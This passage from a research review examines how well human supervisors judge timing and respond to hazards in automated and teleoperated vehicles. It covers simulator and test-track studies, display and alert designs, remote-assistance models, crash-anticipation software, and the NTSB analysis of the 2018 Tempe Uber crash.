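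A hazard also drew people's eyes away from other traffic. At the end of the one-second clips, 10% of participants were looking in the rear-view mirror when there was a hazard, compared with 48% when there was none. A driver who swerves after such a brief look may not know that a car is coming up from behind in the next lane.

Participants who made larger speed errors also tended to make worse decisions, although the correlation (−0.43) did not reach the strict significance level the researchers had set. Errors in the number and position of cars were almost unrelated to decision quality. This fits the idea that speed is what matters for timing. People could also decide correctly without being able to reproduce the scene. Of those who correctly swerved right, 31% afterwards placed no car in the left lane, although a car had been blocking it. A poor reconstruction is therefore weak evidence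 that a driver misjudged the situation when deciding.

### Takeover times and time budgets

Drivers can put their hands on the wheel long before they understand the traffic. In a 2013 simulator study by Gold and colleagues, which Lu and colleagues summarise, drivers looked up an average of 0.5 seconds after a request to take over. They had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds and checked a mirror after about 3. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 129 experiments on takeover times. According to Lu and colleagues' later paper, average takeover times were only about one second in some of the most urgent situations.

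Drivers generally take over more safely when they have more time. In Gold's study, drivers braked and steered more abruptly when they had 5 seconds to avoid a stationary object than when they had 7. In another simulator study, only a few drivers got through a hazardous situation safely with 2 seconds' notice, and drivers did considerably better with 5 or 8. In a third, drivers needed at least 8 seconds to spot a concealed pedestrian hazard as reliably as people who had been driving all along.

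UN Regulation 157, an international rule for Level 3 lane-keeping systems, sets a minimum time where the German act uses only the word "sufficient". As adopted in 2020, it generally requires a vehicle to wait at least 10 seconds after asking the driver to take over before it begins to stop itself, except in a severe failure. In the 2017 clips, 10 seconds was enough for viewers to count the cars, but their speed judgements were still improving at 20 seconds. The regulation's 10 seconds also run until the vehicle starts its own manoeuvre, which is not necessarily when it would reach a hazard.

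Drivers who take over quickly don't always respond to the hazard in time. Louw, Markkula and colleagues (2017), in *Coming back into the loop*, tested this with 75 drivers in a simulator at 70 mph. While the automation drove, some participants saw the road normally, some saw it through simulated fog, and some could not see it at all. Some also had a verbal task or a quiz. The view then cleared, and a signal prompted participants to check whether they needed to intervene. In the critical events, the car ahead braked at 5 m/s² three seconds later.

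Among drivers with no other task, those who had seen the road throughout switched off the automation after 3.7 seconds on average, and those who had seen only heavy fog did so after 4.5 seconds. But the groups began to avoid the car ahead after 4.7 to 5.1 seconds on average, with no reliable difference between them. The drivers who took over early mostly waited before braking or steering. Their takeover time therefore does not show when they thought they would reach the other car.

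Louw and colleagues also calculated the time to contact when each driver began to brake or swerve, by dividing the gap by the closing speed. In all 16 collisions, this time was below about 3.3 seconds. Other drivers who started equally late avoided a collision by steering, whereas every driver who crashed had only braked. Because a driver can still steer round an obstacle when it is too late to stop, some of those who crashed may have judged the time well enough but chosen a manoeuvre that needed more time.

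The drivers may also have misjudged the time because the car ahead was braking. Suppose the gap was 45 metres when the braking began. About 2.1 seconds later, a first-order estimate, which divides the gap by the closing speed, gives 3.3 seconds to collision. The actual time is only 2.2 seconds because the closing speed is still rising. Drivers who relied on first-order estimates would have thought they had 50% more time than they did. The experiment cannot show whether they made this error, because its data do not distinguish braking too late from overestimating the time to collision.

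### Forty minutes of watching

Drivers of Level 2 vehicles have to watch the road continuously, and they get worse at it over time. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), participants watched for hazards while supervising a simulated automated vehicle for 40 minutes. As the drive went on, they detected far fewer hazards and reacted more slowly to those they did detect. They also rated the task as demanding and stressful.

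This decline also occurs in manual driving, but automation seems to make it steeper. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment in which Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton compared manual and automated driving over 40 minutes. Overall, participants detected hazards about equally well in both, but their performance fell more over time when they were supervising. They raised more false alarms and became worse at telling hazardous events from harmless ones.

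Both experiments measured whether people recognised a hazard and how quickly. A driver who doesn't notice a stopped car makes no estimate of when the vehicle will reach it. A driver who notices it late may estimate the remaining time perfectly and still have too little time to stop. If the driver in the opening example notices the car 2.5 seconds late, 1.5 seconds remain, but responding and braking hard take 2.0 seconds, so better judgement of arrival time would not prevent the crash.

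### Hands-off driving by day and after dark

Lee and colleagues' own experiment compared driving with supervising when hazards were frequent, with a potentially dangerous event about once a minute. Forty-eight people made four simulated drives of about nine minutes each through a town at 30 mph. They drove manually once by day and once after dark, and did the same while supervising a hands-off Level 2 system. The researchers told them that the system could not detect or respond to hazards.

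In half of these events, a pedestrian walked into the road from the left or right, or an oncoming car turned across the participant's path. The table shows when participants first braked or steered, measured from the start of the dangerous movement. The times to contact come from the coefficients of the study's statistical model, averaged over daytime and dark conditions.

| Hazard | First response, driving | First response, supervising | Time to contact left, driving | Time to contact left, supervising |
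|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | 0.58 s before | 0.39 s after | 3.6 s | 2.8 s |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s after | 0.66 s after | 3.8 s | 3.1 s |
| Oncoming car turning | 1.64 s before | 0.59 s before | 3.8 s | 2.8 s |

Supervisors responded 0.6 to 1.1 seconds later than drivers and had 0.7 to 1.0 seconds less before contact. The figures for the left-hand pedestrian are not quite consistent, because the pedestrian stepped out with 2.0 seconds left, so a response 0.39 seconds later should leave 1.6 seconds, not 2.8. The two measures may use different reference points or averages, but both show supervisors responding later.

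Late noticing does not explain the difference, because participants first looked at the hazards about as early when supervising as when driving. In the one event with a reliable difference, supervisors looked earlier, which Lee and colleagues think may be a chance result. Participants also looked at the left-hand pedestrians about half a second later after dark than by day, but did not brake or steer any later when those pedestrians crossed. They seem to have been waiting for something other than the first sight of a person near the road.

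Supervisors mostly waited until a pedestrian stepped out before reacting, whereas drivers responded to people who might step out. When a pedestrian approached from the right after dark and stopped at the kerb without crossing, the statistical model implies that a typical participant reacted 42% of the time when driving but only 5% when supervising.

The supervisors may have expected the system to act despite being told that it wouldn't. They also had to move their hands to the wheel. They had been told to keep the automation on as much as possible, and touching the brake switched it off, which gave them a reason to wait that manual drivers didn't have. The researchers may also have widened the gap by counting any steering movement of more than two degrees as a response, since some ordinary corrections by manual drivers may have passed for early responses. These explanations could all be true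 even if the supervisors correctly judged when they would reach the pedestrian.

### Silent failures

*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) studied steering failures that gave the driver no warning. Twenty people supervised a simulated vehicle as it went round a bend at 8 m/s. At some point in each trial the vehicle began to turn too much or too little and drifted towards the edge of the road. Participants pulled a paddle behind the wheel to take over. The time budget ran from the start of the failure, whether or not the driver had noticed it, until the vehicle would leave the road. It varied from 2.2 to 19.5 seconds.

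On average, the time left at takeover was

0.33 + 0.36 × F

seconds, where F is the time budget. With a budget of 2.0 seconds, drivers took over after about 0.95 seconds and had 1.05 left. With 4.0 seconds they took over after 2.2 and had 1.8 left, and with 8.0 seconds they took over after 4.8 and had 3.2 left. Doubling the budget therefore gave them more time in reserve, but they also used much of the extra time before acting.

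An average takeover time is therefore a poor value for R, the response time in the condition for a successful intervention. In the slowest of these examples, the driver needed less than half of the 4.8 seconds to move a hand. A designer who assumed that drivers need 4.8 seconds would conclude that they could not handle an emergency with a budget of 2.0 seconds, although the participants usually did.

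Participants gained 0.36 seconds of reserve for each extra second of budget, which also gives a clue to how people decide when to act. They would have gained no reserve if they had always taken over with the same time left before leaving the road, and judged that time correctly. With a fixed reaction time, they would have gained a full second. Mole and colleagues think participants may have responded to error accumulated over time, much as Markkula and colleagues suggested for looming. However, participants could have produced a similar pattern by misjudging the time left by different amounts in fast and slow drifts, and the experiment did not measure their estimates.

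Individual drivers varied a good deal from one trial to the next, which accounted for about 61% of the predicted spread in the time left at takeover. Differences between drivers accounted for about 35%. Even if an employer selected the best safety operators, they would therefore still sometimes take over late. Listening for target letters while supervising reduced the time left by another 0.1 seconds and made it slightly more variable.

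The vehicle left the road in only about 0.25% of trials. From the variation in responses, Mole and colleagues predicted that 1.3% of drivers would act too late if they had 2.0 seconds to respond, rising to 4.4% for those doing the listening task. These participants had 192 trials each and expected a failure in every one. Zhang and colleagues found in their review that people respond about a second more slowly to an unexpected takeover request if they have not experienced one before. Mole and colleagues predicted that, with an extra second of delay, more than 75% of failures would end outside the lane in their two examples. In both, the vehicle stops turning on a bend, leaving the driver 1.6 seconds on a rural road at 60 mph or 2.7 seconds on a motorway at 70 mph.

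### Two models of a late response

Mole and colleagues also describe work by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues on silent failures of adaptive cruise control, which normally keeps a car's distance from the one ahead. Drivers braked later when this system failed than when they were driving manually. Two changes to a model of manual braking reproduced the delay. In the manual model, the driver adds up looming over time and brakes when the total reaches a limit. The modified models can both be written as

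total = ∫ k(L − E) dt

where L is the looming the driver sees and E is the looming the driver expects to see if the automation is working. For manual driving, k is 1 and E is zero. In one model of supervision, k is smaller, so evidence of danger accumulates more slowly. In the other, E is greater than zero, so the driver discounts looming that the automation should soon deal with.

A simplified calculation shows how much difference this can make. The vehicle approaches a stopped car at 15 m/s from 60 metres, and the driver brakes when the total reaches 0.03 radians (a made-up limit). A manual driver brakes 30 metres from the car, with 2.0 seconds left. If k is halved, the driver brakes at 20 metres, with 1.3 seconds left. If k stays at 1 but the driver expects the automation to begin a comfortable stop at 37.5 metres, the total stays at zero until then because everything looks as expected.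 After that, the total grows only by the difference between the looming the driver sees and the looming a comfortable stop would produce. It reaches the limit 13.5 metres from the stopped car, with 0.9 seconds left. Hard braking requires 1.0 second, so the vehicle hits the car.

Neither model contains an estimate of arrival time that could be wrong. A driver in either model could correctly say how many seconds remained before reaching the hazard and would still brake late.

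The two models have different practical implications. If drivers discount looming because they expect the car to brake, convincing them that it won't should remove the delay, but this may not help if evidence accumulates more slowly when someone is not driving. Both models reproduced the braking delays, but Mole and colleagues noted that nobody had applied either to steering after a silent failure. Their own equation describes when people take over but doesn't explain why.

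### Expecting the car to act

On a test track in Sweden, many drivers watched their car approach an obstacle and did nothing until it was too late to avoid a crash. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analysed 76 of these drives. Victor and colleagues had already reported the crashes in 2018, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

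The researchers used the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a person does the work of the automation. A safety driver in the back seat drove a Volvo at up to 70 km/h behind another car, while the participant in the front supervised for 30 minutes. The researchers had told the participant that the system might not deal with objects in the lane, and that the participant would have to steer or brake. A stationary object, either an inflatable car or a rubbish bag, was visible for a few seconds from about 206 metres away before the car ahead hid it again. When the car ahead swerved and revealed the object, the participant was 60 metres away, about 3 seconds from reaching it.

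Twenty-one of the 76 participants hit it. All but one of the 76 had their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Of those who crashed, a third never touched the wheel, about half never began to steer, and none braked.

Participants' expectations of the automation distinguished those who crashed from those who didn't better than their attention did. After the drive, they rated how much they had trusted the automation to handle the situation. All 21 who crashed were among the 46 with high trust, and none of the 26 with low trust crashed. Both groups showed surprise at about the same time, typically more than 7 seconds before reaching the object. But the low-trust group typically began to steer 1.9 seconds before reaching it, and the high-trust group 1.1 seconds before. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, 95% of those who crashed had expected the automation to act.

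This supports the model in which drivers discount looming, because people in the same car, with the same task, responded earlier when they did not expect help. However, participants rated their trust after the event, and someone who has just hit an obstacle may well conclude that they must have been relying on the car. More than half of the high-trust participants also avoided the object, so trust alone did not determine the outcome. Those who crashed seemed to show surprise later than other high-trust participants, although the difference was not statistically reliable. An earlier analysis found that 70% of those who crashed had looked at the road ahead relatively little during the preceding half hour. They were watching at the end, but may not have been following the situation closely enough to recognise that the car was not reacting.

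Making people hold the wheel did not help. Participants who had to keep their hands on it typically began to steer with 1.3 seconds left, and the others with 1.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lee and colleagues, however, cite an experiment in which hands-on drivers responded faster to a silent failure than hands-off drivers. The type of failure may matter, since drivers can feel a steering fault through the wheel, but not a stationary object ahead. Participants reacted visibly to the larger object, an inflatable car, two seconds earlier than to the bag, but did not steer reliably earlier.

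Most participants who reacted more than 7 seconds in advance had plenty of time to judge when they would reach the object, and many of those who crashed were probably waiting for the car to act. But Pipkorn and colleagues report that 77% of those who crashed said they had not realised they needed to act, or had realised it too late. A driver who knew the car would not steer, but thought 2 seconds remained when there was only 1, could have given the same answer. To tell whether drivers misjudged the time or expected the car to act, researchers would have to ask some drivers when the car would reach the object and others whether it would stop.

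## Displays and software that supply the timing

The software in an automated vehicle has accurate figures for the vehicle's speed, its planned path and its distance from any hazard the software has detected. Supervisors have to judge all of this by eye. Designers can reduce that work by displaying where the vehicle will be in the next few seconds, or by letting software work out when to call for help. A display of the vehicle's plans might also help drivers like those on the Swedish test track, who watched the road but expected the car to steer.

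### Showing where the vehicle will be

A display could draw a marker on the road where the vehicle will be in 3 seconds. At a steady 15 m/s, the marker is 45 metres ahead. When the stopped car in the opening example is 60 metres away, the marker is 15 metres short of it, and one second later the marker reaches the car. The supervisor then knows, without estimating, that 3 seconds remain. The marker can also allow for planned acceleration, which people tend to ignore. For a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s and gaining 2 m/s every second, the marker would be 39 metres ahead instead of 30.

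A carmaker tested a simpler version in a simulator with 48 of its employees. A head-up display showed three markers above an icon of the car, between lines marking the lane edges. The markers showed where the car would be across the lane in 1, 2 and 3 seconds, but not how far it was from any object. Half of the participants had this display, and the others had an arrow that appeared only when the car's planned path changed. Both displays also showed a yellow triangle when the automation detected an object 8.2 seconds ahead.

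Participants kept their hands off the wheel and supervised a 20-minute drive on an urban expressway. The automation overtook slower vehicles and steered round one object, then failed to detect another and headed straight for it. Of the participants with the markers, 19 of 21 avoided the object, compared with 13 of 23 with the arrow (the researchers discarded four people's data). On average, the marker group put their hands on the wheel with 4.0 seconds left and took over the steering with 3.1 seconds left, compared with 2.2 and 2.0 seconds for the arrow group.

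The researchers think the markers helped because they visibly failed to bend round the object. The missing triangle could have warned both groups, but it evidently worked less well than a path that looked wrong. Nobody drove without a display, so the experiment does not show how much either display helped. Each person also experienced only one failure, and the researchers asked whether the benefit would last once drivers were used to the markers.

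An online experiment tested whether people can interpret an automated vehicle's planned path. In it, 394 drivers in Australia saw six photographs of traffic, each with a coloured path showing the vehicle's next manoeuvre. Some paths were safe and others led to a crash. Participants correctly judged 87% of the time whether a person needed to intervene, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

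That figure needs caution because every photograph included a path, leaving no comparison with judgements made without one, and because the instructions had already told participants to intervene when the path was unsafe. The 3,151 recorded answers come to eight per person rather than six, so they may include two practice photographs. The colours were also ambiguous, since a steady speed fitted both green (maintaining speed or going faster) and yellow (neither accelerating nor braking). Participants answered faster when the path was unsafe (4.8 seconds, compared with 6.0) but made more mistakes. The photographs were still, so participants judged what the vehicle would do but not when it would do it.

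### When the automation has not seen the hazard

The main objection to such displays is that they depend on the software that may have failed. If the software fails to detect a stopped car, the display cannot draw a box round the car or count down to it. A supervisor who is used to having hazards pointed out may also stop looking for them.

The first problem is less serious for a display of the planned path than for other displays. The vehicle has a plan even when it has missed the hazard, so the displayed path runs straight through the stopped car, and anyone looking at both can see the mistake. The simulator experiment tested this case, and its result is the best evidence against the objection. However, the path helps only if the vehicle follows it. If the steering failed, the displayed path could look safe while the vehicle drifted off the road.

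Boxes around detected road users might reveal a failure in another way, because a road user without a box is one the automation has missed. Half of the photographs in the online experiment had such boxes, and the boxes made no difference to speed or accuracy. But they were the same in the safe and unsafe versions of each scene, so a missing box never indicated a failure, and the experiment did not test the boxes' most useful function.

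The evidence that people may stop checking comes mainly from the Coventry experiment. The amber border, which Bogg and Birrell call a double-edged sword, made participants less likely to hand a vehicle over even when help was needed.

The result has other possible explanations. Participants had learned that amber meant a stop that was probably temporary, so it was reasonable to leave the vehicle alone. When the researchers removed the alert, the border apparently stayed green, which was supposed to mean that the vehicle was moving, so participants may have thought the stopped vehicle's display was faulty. The event without an alert was also always a vehicle's last in the session. The result shows that people act on the information in a display, but it doesn't clearly show that they stop looking at the road.

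Bogg and Birrell recommend that a vehicle confirm when it is performing as expected and send no message when it is uncertain. This could work for a stuck vehicle. In a silent failure at speed, however, the automation detects no problem, so it would keep confirming that it was performing as expected until the crash.

People can lower their trust when a display gives them reason to. In the online experiment, they rated their trust in the vehicle at 5.5 out of 7 when the displayed path was safe and 2.2 when it was not. But they were looking at the path when they gave those ratings, and neither six photographs nor a 20-minute drive can show whether a supervisor would still compare the path with the road after weeks without a failure.

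### Countdowns, timers and requests

A countdown would show the supervisor how much time remains before the vehicle reaches the hazard. It could remove the errors in judging that time caused by speed, acceleration and the size of the hazard, but only for hazards that the automation has detected.

The designer would also have to choose what to count down to. If a driver needs 1.0 second to respond and another 1.0 second for hard braking, a countdown to the collision still shows 2 seconds at the last moment the driver can start responding in time. A countdown to that moment would be more useful, but the software would have to assume how quickly the driver responds. None of the experiments in this section gave supervisors a countdown to a hazard, so they do not show whether one would speed up responses or change trust in the automation.

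The timer in the Coventry experiment counted up from the moment a vehicle stopped. In interviews, many participants said it helped them decide whether to step in. But the timer had no end point, so participants had to decide for themselves how long to wait, which was hard because they could not see whether passengers were still getting in or out. One described starting to suspect a malfunction as the seconds passed. Some asked for cameras inside the vehicle or messages about the passengers' progress.

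A takeover request supplies the timing more crudely, because the software determines when the driver should start to act. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a 2025 review, defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious input. In the simulator experiment in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), the request came 7 seconds before the vehicle would reach a crash scene. Drivers heard three beeps, saw the words "Please Take Over!" on the windscreen, and were instructed to leave their memory task at once.

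Such a message tells drivers to act but not how long they have. A driver with 7 seconds can check the mirrors before steering, but one with 3 seconds may have to brake immediately. If every request sounds the same, drivers still have to judge from the road how much time they have.

### Vibration

A vibrating vest can direct attention to a hazard without adding anything to the screen. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, tested one at Cranfield University with 18 people. Participants monitored a simulated ground vehicle or drone using four camera views, the vest alone with the screens off, or both together. Up to three other vehicles or drones approached from about 50 metres away at 15 m/s. For the ground vehicle, the position of a one-second vibration on the person's back showed each threat's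 direction. For the drone, the front of the vest also showed the threat's height.

Participants rated their own awareness after each trial. The score adds ratings of understanding and available attention, then subtracts a rating of how demanding the situation was.

| | Screens only | Vest only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground vehicle | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Drone | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |

(For the ground vehicle with both, the paper's text gives 23.7 instead.) Across the two vehicle types, scores were reliably higher with the vest, whether or not the screens were on, and the vest did not increase workload. Wang and colleagues conclude that vibration alone is enough for hazard awareness.

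That claim is stronger than the ratings support. Participants also pressed a key when they were ready to report the number, positions and order of the threats, but the published results don't include their accuracy or response times. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which such ratings reflected people's confidence more than their knowledge. People who could not see the road at all felt more aware than people who could, which may be a reason for concern.

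The vest also signalled the direction of a threat but not the time left before it arrived, which faster pulses for nearer threats could convey. At 15 m/s, a vehicle 50 metres away takes about 3.3 seconds to arrive. If three one-second vibrations followed one another, the last would end about 0.3 seconds before the first vehicle arrived. The simulation also supplied every cue correctly, so nobody faced a threat that the vest had missed.

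### Correcting a delayed picture

A remote supervisor's picture shows the vehicle farther from the hazard than it is now. A predictive display redraws the picture as the scene should look at the present moment. Sharma, Calder and Rajamani (2025), in *Predictive Display for Teleoperation Based on Vector Fields Using Lidar-Camera Fusion*, do this in several steps:

1. The software estimates the vehicle's present position and orientation from satellite positioning and a gyroscope.
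2. It takes points whose distances a lidar (a laser scanner) has measured, and calculates how far each has shifted in the camera's view.
3. It estimates the shift for the rest of the picture from these points, then moves the pixels accordingly.

In the earlier example of a stopped car seen with a 300-millisecond delay, the redrawn car would be about 8% wider, and a supervisor would no longer have to allow for the delay.

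Sharma and colleagues tested the method on two collections of recorded drives. The redrawn pictures matched the true present view much better than the delayed ones did. The test compared only pictures, so it does not show that people judge arrival times better with the redrawn ones.

No predictive display can show a pedestrian who stepped out after the camera took its last available picture. If the software corrects only for the vehicle's own motion, a crossing cyclist will also appear behind their true position. Because the picture looks current, the supervisor may be less likely to allow for that error than with an obviously late one.

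### Advice that allows for the answer's delay

A remote assistant's response time also matters. Suppose an oncoming car is 4.0 seconds from a junction and the automated vehicle needs 3.5 seconds to turn across its path. Turning now is safe, but if the assistant's approval takes effect one second later, the two vehicles will collide.

*LAVQA* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a display that accounts for the delay before an assistant's answer takes effect. The vehicle sends the assistant an overhead view with a question, such as whether a gap is long enough. Software predicts where other road users may be when the answer takes effect and colours each part of the view by the probability of a collision there, with green for areas that are still safe after the delay and red for those that are not. As the delay grows, the green areas shrink or move.

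Xie and colleagues tested the idea in a driving simulator, with 100 runs for each combination of manoeuvre, delay and method. A computer rule replaced the assistant and braked the vehicle if the predicted probability of a collision exceeded 0.3. In the comparison runs, the rule ignored the delay. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision.

| Delay | Merging, delay ignored | Merging, delay allowed for | Right turn, delay ignored | Right turn, delay allowed for |
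|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | 100% | 16% | 81% | 9% |
| 300 ms | 100% | 37% | 83% | 34% |
| 400 ms | 100% | 66% | 97% | 73% |

Allowing for the delay prevented most collisions when the delay was 200 milliseconds, but far fewer when it was 400. Xie and colleagues count the human response as part of the delay, yet hardly anyone could read a question, study a coloured map and answer within 400 milliseconds. The results therefore apply better to network delay than to human response time. The experiment does not show whether people can use the map quickly enough to benefit from it.

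As a further safeguard, the vehicle's own planner checks whether the assistant's answer is still possible before carrying it out, and rejects instructions that are out of date. This check does not depend on the assistant's timing.

### Calling a person only when two vehicles could meet

Software can also spare people the task of watching for conflicts. Hickert, Li and Wu (2021), in *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, propose a rule for automated vehicles joining a motorway. It uses reachability analysis, which works out every place a vehicle could get to within a set time, called the horizon. If a vehicle has speed v and maximum acceleration a, the farthest it can travel within a horizon t is

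d = vt + ½at².

The software compares this distance with each vehicle's distance from the merge point. It calls a remote driver only if both the automated vehicle and a vehicle on the motorway could reach that point within the horizon.

Suppose the horizon is 6 seconds and both vehicles can accelerate at up to 1.5 m/s² (an assumed figure). The automated vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s, 140 metres from the merge point. It could cover 147 metres in 6 seconds, so it meets its half of the condition. A car on the motorway is travelling at 30 m/s, 250 metres from the merge point. It could cover only 207 metres in that time, so the software does not call a remote driver yet. About 1.4 seconds later, the car is 207 metres away and the software makes the call. The car would need at least 6 seconds to reach the merge point from there, so the remote driver has at least 6 seconds before it arrives.

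The rule does not predict a collision. At steady speeds, the two vehicles would reach the merge point 1.3 seconds apart. The rule will therefore call people to many merges that would have gone well, but it does not depend on predicting what the other driver will do.

Hickert and colleagues also calculate how many remote drivers such a service needs. If an average of A would be busy at any moment with unlimited staff, and k are on duty, the share of calls that find nobody free is

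P = (Aᵏ / k!) / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᵏ/k!).

With 600 calls an hour and an average of 30 seconds per merge, an average of 5 merges would need a remote driver at any time (A = 5). Ten remote drivers would miss 1.8% of calls, and 14 would miss about 0.05%. A missed call cannot wait in a queue because the merge is already under way.

Automated vehicles already on the motorway could reduce the number of calls by sharing their plans and slowing to open a gap. In one example with five such vehicles, the chance that a given human-driven car triggers a call falls from 10% to 7.8%. It falls further if human drivers tend to bunch behind the cooperating vehicles. In this analysis, the number of remote drivers needed per automated vehicle falls as automated vehicles become more common.

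These results were calculated without testing people, and they assume that a remote driver who gets a call in time will handle the merge as safely as an attentive driver would. Hickert and colleagues chose a horizon of 5 to 8 seconds because people in at least one setting needed that long to take control safely. But the viewers in the experiment by Lu and colleagues were still improving their estimates of other cars' speeds after 12 seconds. With a 12-second horizon, the car in the example could cover 468 metres instead of 207, so many more merges would require a call. Like most displays, the rule also depends on sensors, so nobody gets a call if they miss the car on the motorway.

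### Software that anticipates crashes

Other software is designed to predict crashes from video and could alert a supervisor who has not noticed the danger. In *A Gaze Data-based Comparative Study to Build a Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Karim and Qin compared a 2022 model of this kind with six volunteers. Each volunteer watched 100 five-second dashcam clips twice while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Half of the clips contained a crash.

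On average, volunteers first looked at a road user involved in the crash 2.61 seconds before it happened. Li and colleagues treat this as the earliest moment the volunteers could have anticipated the crash, because they may have realised only later that it was coming. The model's warning came 1.02 seconds before that first look on average, so the researchers concluded that the model anticipated crashes at least that much earlier than people did. In about 7% of trials, volunteers did not look at any of the road users involved before the crash.

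The model's lead may be partly an artefact. Volunteers took an average of 0.81 seconds to look at a road user involved in the crash after one appeared, so the road user must have appeared about 3.4 seconds before the crash. The model's average warning came about 3.6 seconds before the crash, when there was often nothing relevant to see, so the model may have been responding to the general look of the clip. The clips came from the Car Crash Dataset, which *NSF-HRPT* (2026) describes as combining 1,500 crash videos with 3,000 normal ones from a separate collection. A model could learn to tell the two kinds of footage apart, which would be useless in a vehicle.

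Early warnings are also easier to achieve if false alarms do not count, because a model that warns at a lower threshold will do so earlier but will be wrong more often. Li and colleagues could not measure people's false alarms either, and assumed that people made none.

Researchers now use several measures together. *NSF-HRPT* scores its model on how well it separates crash clips from normal ones, how long before the crash its first valid warning comes, and how many of the objects it picks out are involved in the crash. *Observe Before You Alert* (2026) describes newer video datasets that also label when an alert should come, so researchers can count a warning as too early as well as too late. These measures allow a fairer comparison between models, but they do not show how a model compares with a human supervisor.

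*Domain-Enhanced Dual-Branch Model for Efficient and Interpretable Accident Anticipation* (2025) found that dropping video frames or covering half of the picture made its accident-anticipation model more likely to predict a crash, while halving the resolution had little effect. The researchers attribute this to dashcams sometimes losing the picture in real crashes. In a control room, such a model would give more false alarms when the mobile connection was bad, which is also when the supervisor would find them hardest to check.

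## Crash and incident records from public roads

After a crash, investigators can often use the vehicle's logs, its camera video and the manufacturer's written account to work out to a fraction of a second when the supervisor looked up, braked or steered. They hardly ever have the supervisor's own estimate of how much time was left. The records also omit hazards that supervisors handled well, because a driver who brakes in time for a stopped car has no crash to report. Investigators can therefore use the records to find how late supervisors acted in the crashes that happened, but not how often supervisors act late, and they can only sometimes tell why.

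*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) draws on filings with the road safety agency NHTSA about crashes in which a Tesla driver-assistance system was reportedly on. Such filings are partly redacted, which limits what anyone outside the agency can learn from them.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The software had been driving for about 19 minutes, and the only person in the vehicle was a safety operator in the driver's seat. The times below come from the investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

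| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Speeding up to about 44 mph | Looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian about 107 metres ahead and classes her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Lidar classes her by turns as an unknown object and a vehicle, never in the test vehicle's path | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classes her as a bicycle, still not in the path | Looking down |
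| 1.5 | Classes her as an unknown object partly in the lane, and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classes her as a bicycle in the path, and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off when the operator steers | Steers left |

The vehicle hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

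The software's main error was in predicting where the pedestrian would go. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and predicted that she would stay where she was or, after a moment, that she would travel along the next lane. It could predict that she would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

The operator was not watching the road. For 34% of the time the vehicle was moving, she was looking down towards the console, where her phone was streaming a television show. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, for up to 6.9 seconds at a time. On an earlier pass along the same road she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight.

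She steered about one second after looking up, which is an ordinary response time. Police tests showed that the vehicle could brake at about 9.0 m/s² on that road. From 19 m/s, the manoeuvre time M is 19 / (2 × 9.0), or about 1.1 seconds, so the vehicle could have stopped in time only if braking had begun before she looked up.

The operator did not misjudge when the vehicle would reach the pedestrian, because she did not know the pedestrian was there. Each time she looked down, she presumably expected that nothing would need her attention for the next few seconds, but that is an expectation about the road and the automation, not a judgement about when a particular hazard would be reached. The expectation had probably been right before, since she had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB calls her long glances a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency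 to monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails.

### What an attentive operator could have done

According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. The lower figure allows for a curve in the road, where drivers tend not to look beyond their own lane. Even an attentive operator might have missed her until the road straightened, 3.9 seconds before impact, when the vehicle was 74 metres away. The NTSB calculated that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the vehicle in time.

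That figure looks cautious. It seems to come from subtracting the 2.1 seconds the vehicle needs to stop, instead of the shorter manoeuvre time. From 20 m/s the vehicle stops in about 22 metres, so it could have continued at full speed for another 52 metres, or 2.6 seconds. With a response time of 1.0 second, the operator would have had 1.6 seconds to notice the pedestrian and decide, instead of 0.9.

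Volvo had fitted the vehicle with an emergency braking system, which Uber disabled whenever its own software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with that system switched on and 20 variations in how the pedestrian walked. The system braked 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 variations, slowing down was enough to miss her because it gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the vehicle hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo was testing its own product, but the results suggest that a supervisor who thinks it is too late to stop for someone crossing the road should brake anyway.

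Uber relied on the operator in such emergencies. When the software calculated that a collision was imminent, it delayed hard braking for one second, partly so that the operator could take over, but it didn't alert her. In Tempe, this delay began 1.2 seconds before impact. Braking to a stop would have taken 1.1 seconds, leaving the operator 0.1 seconds to respond. She could have intervened successfully only by spotting the pedestrian herself, well before the software detected the danger. Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one about five months earlier, so nobody else was watching.

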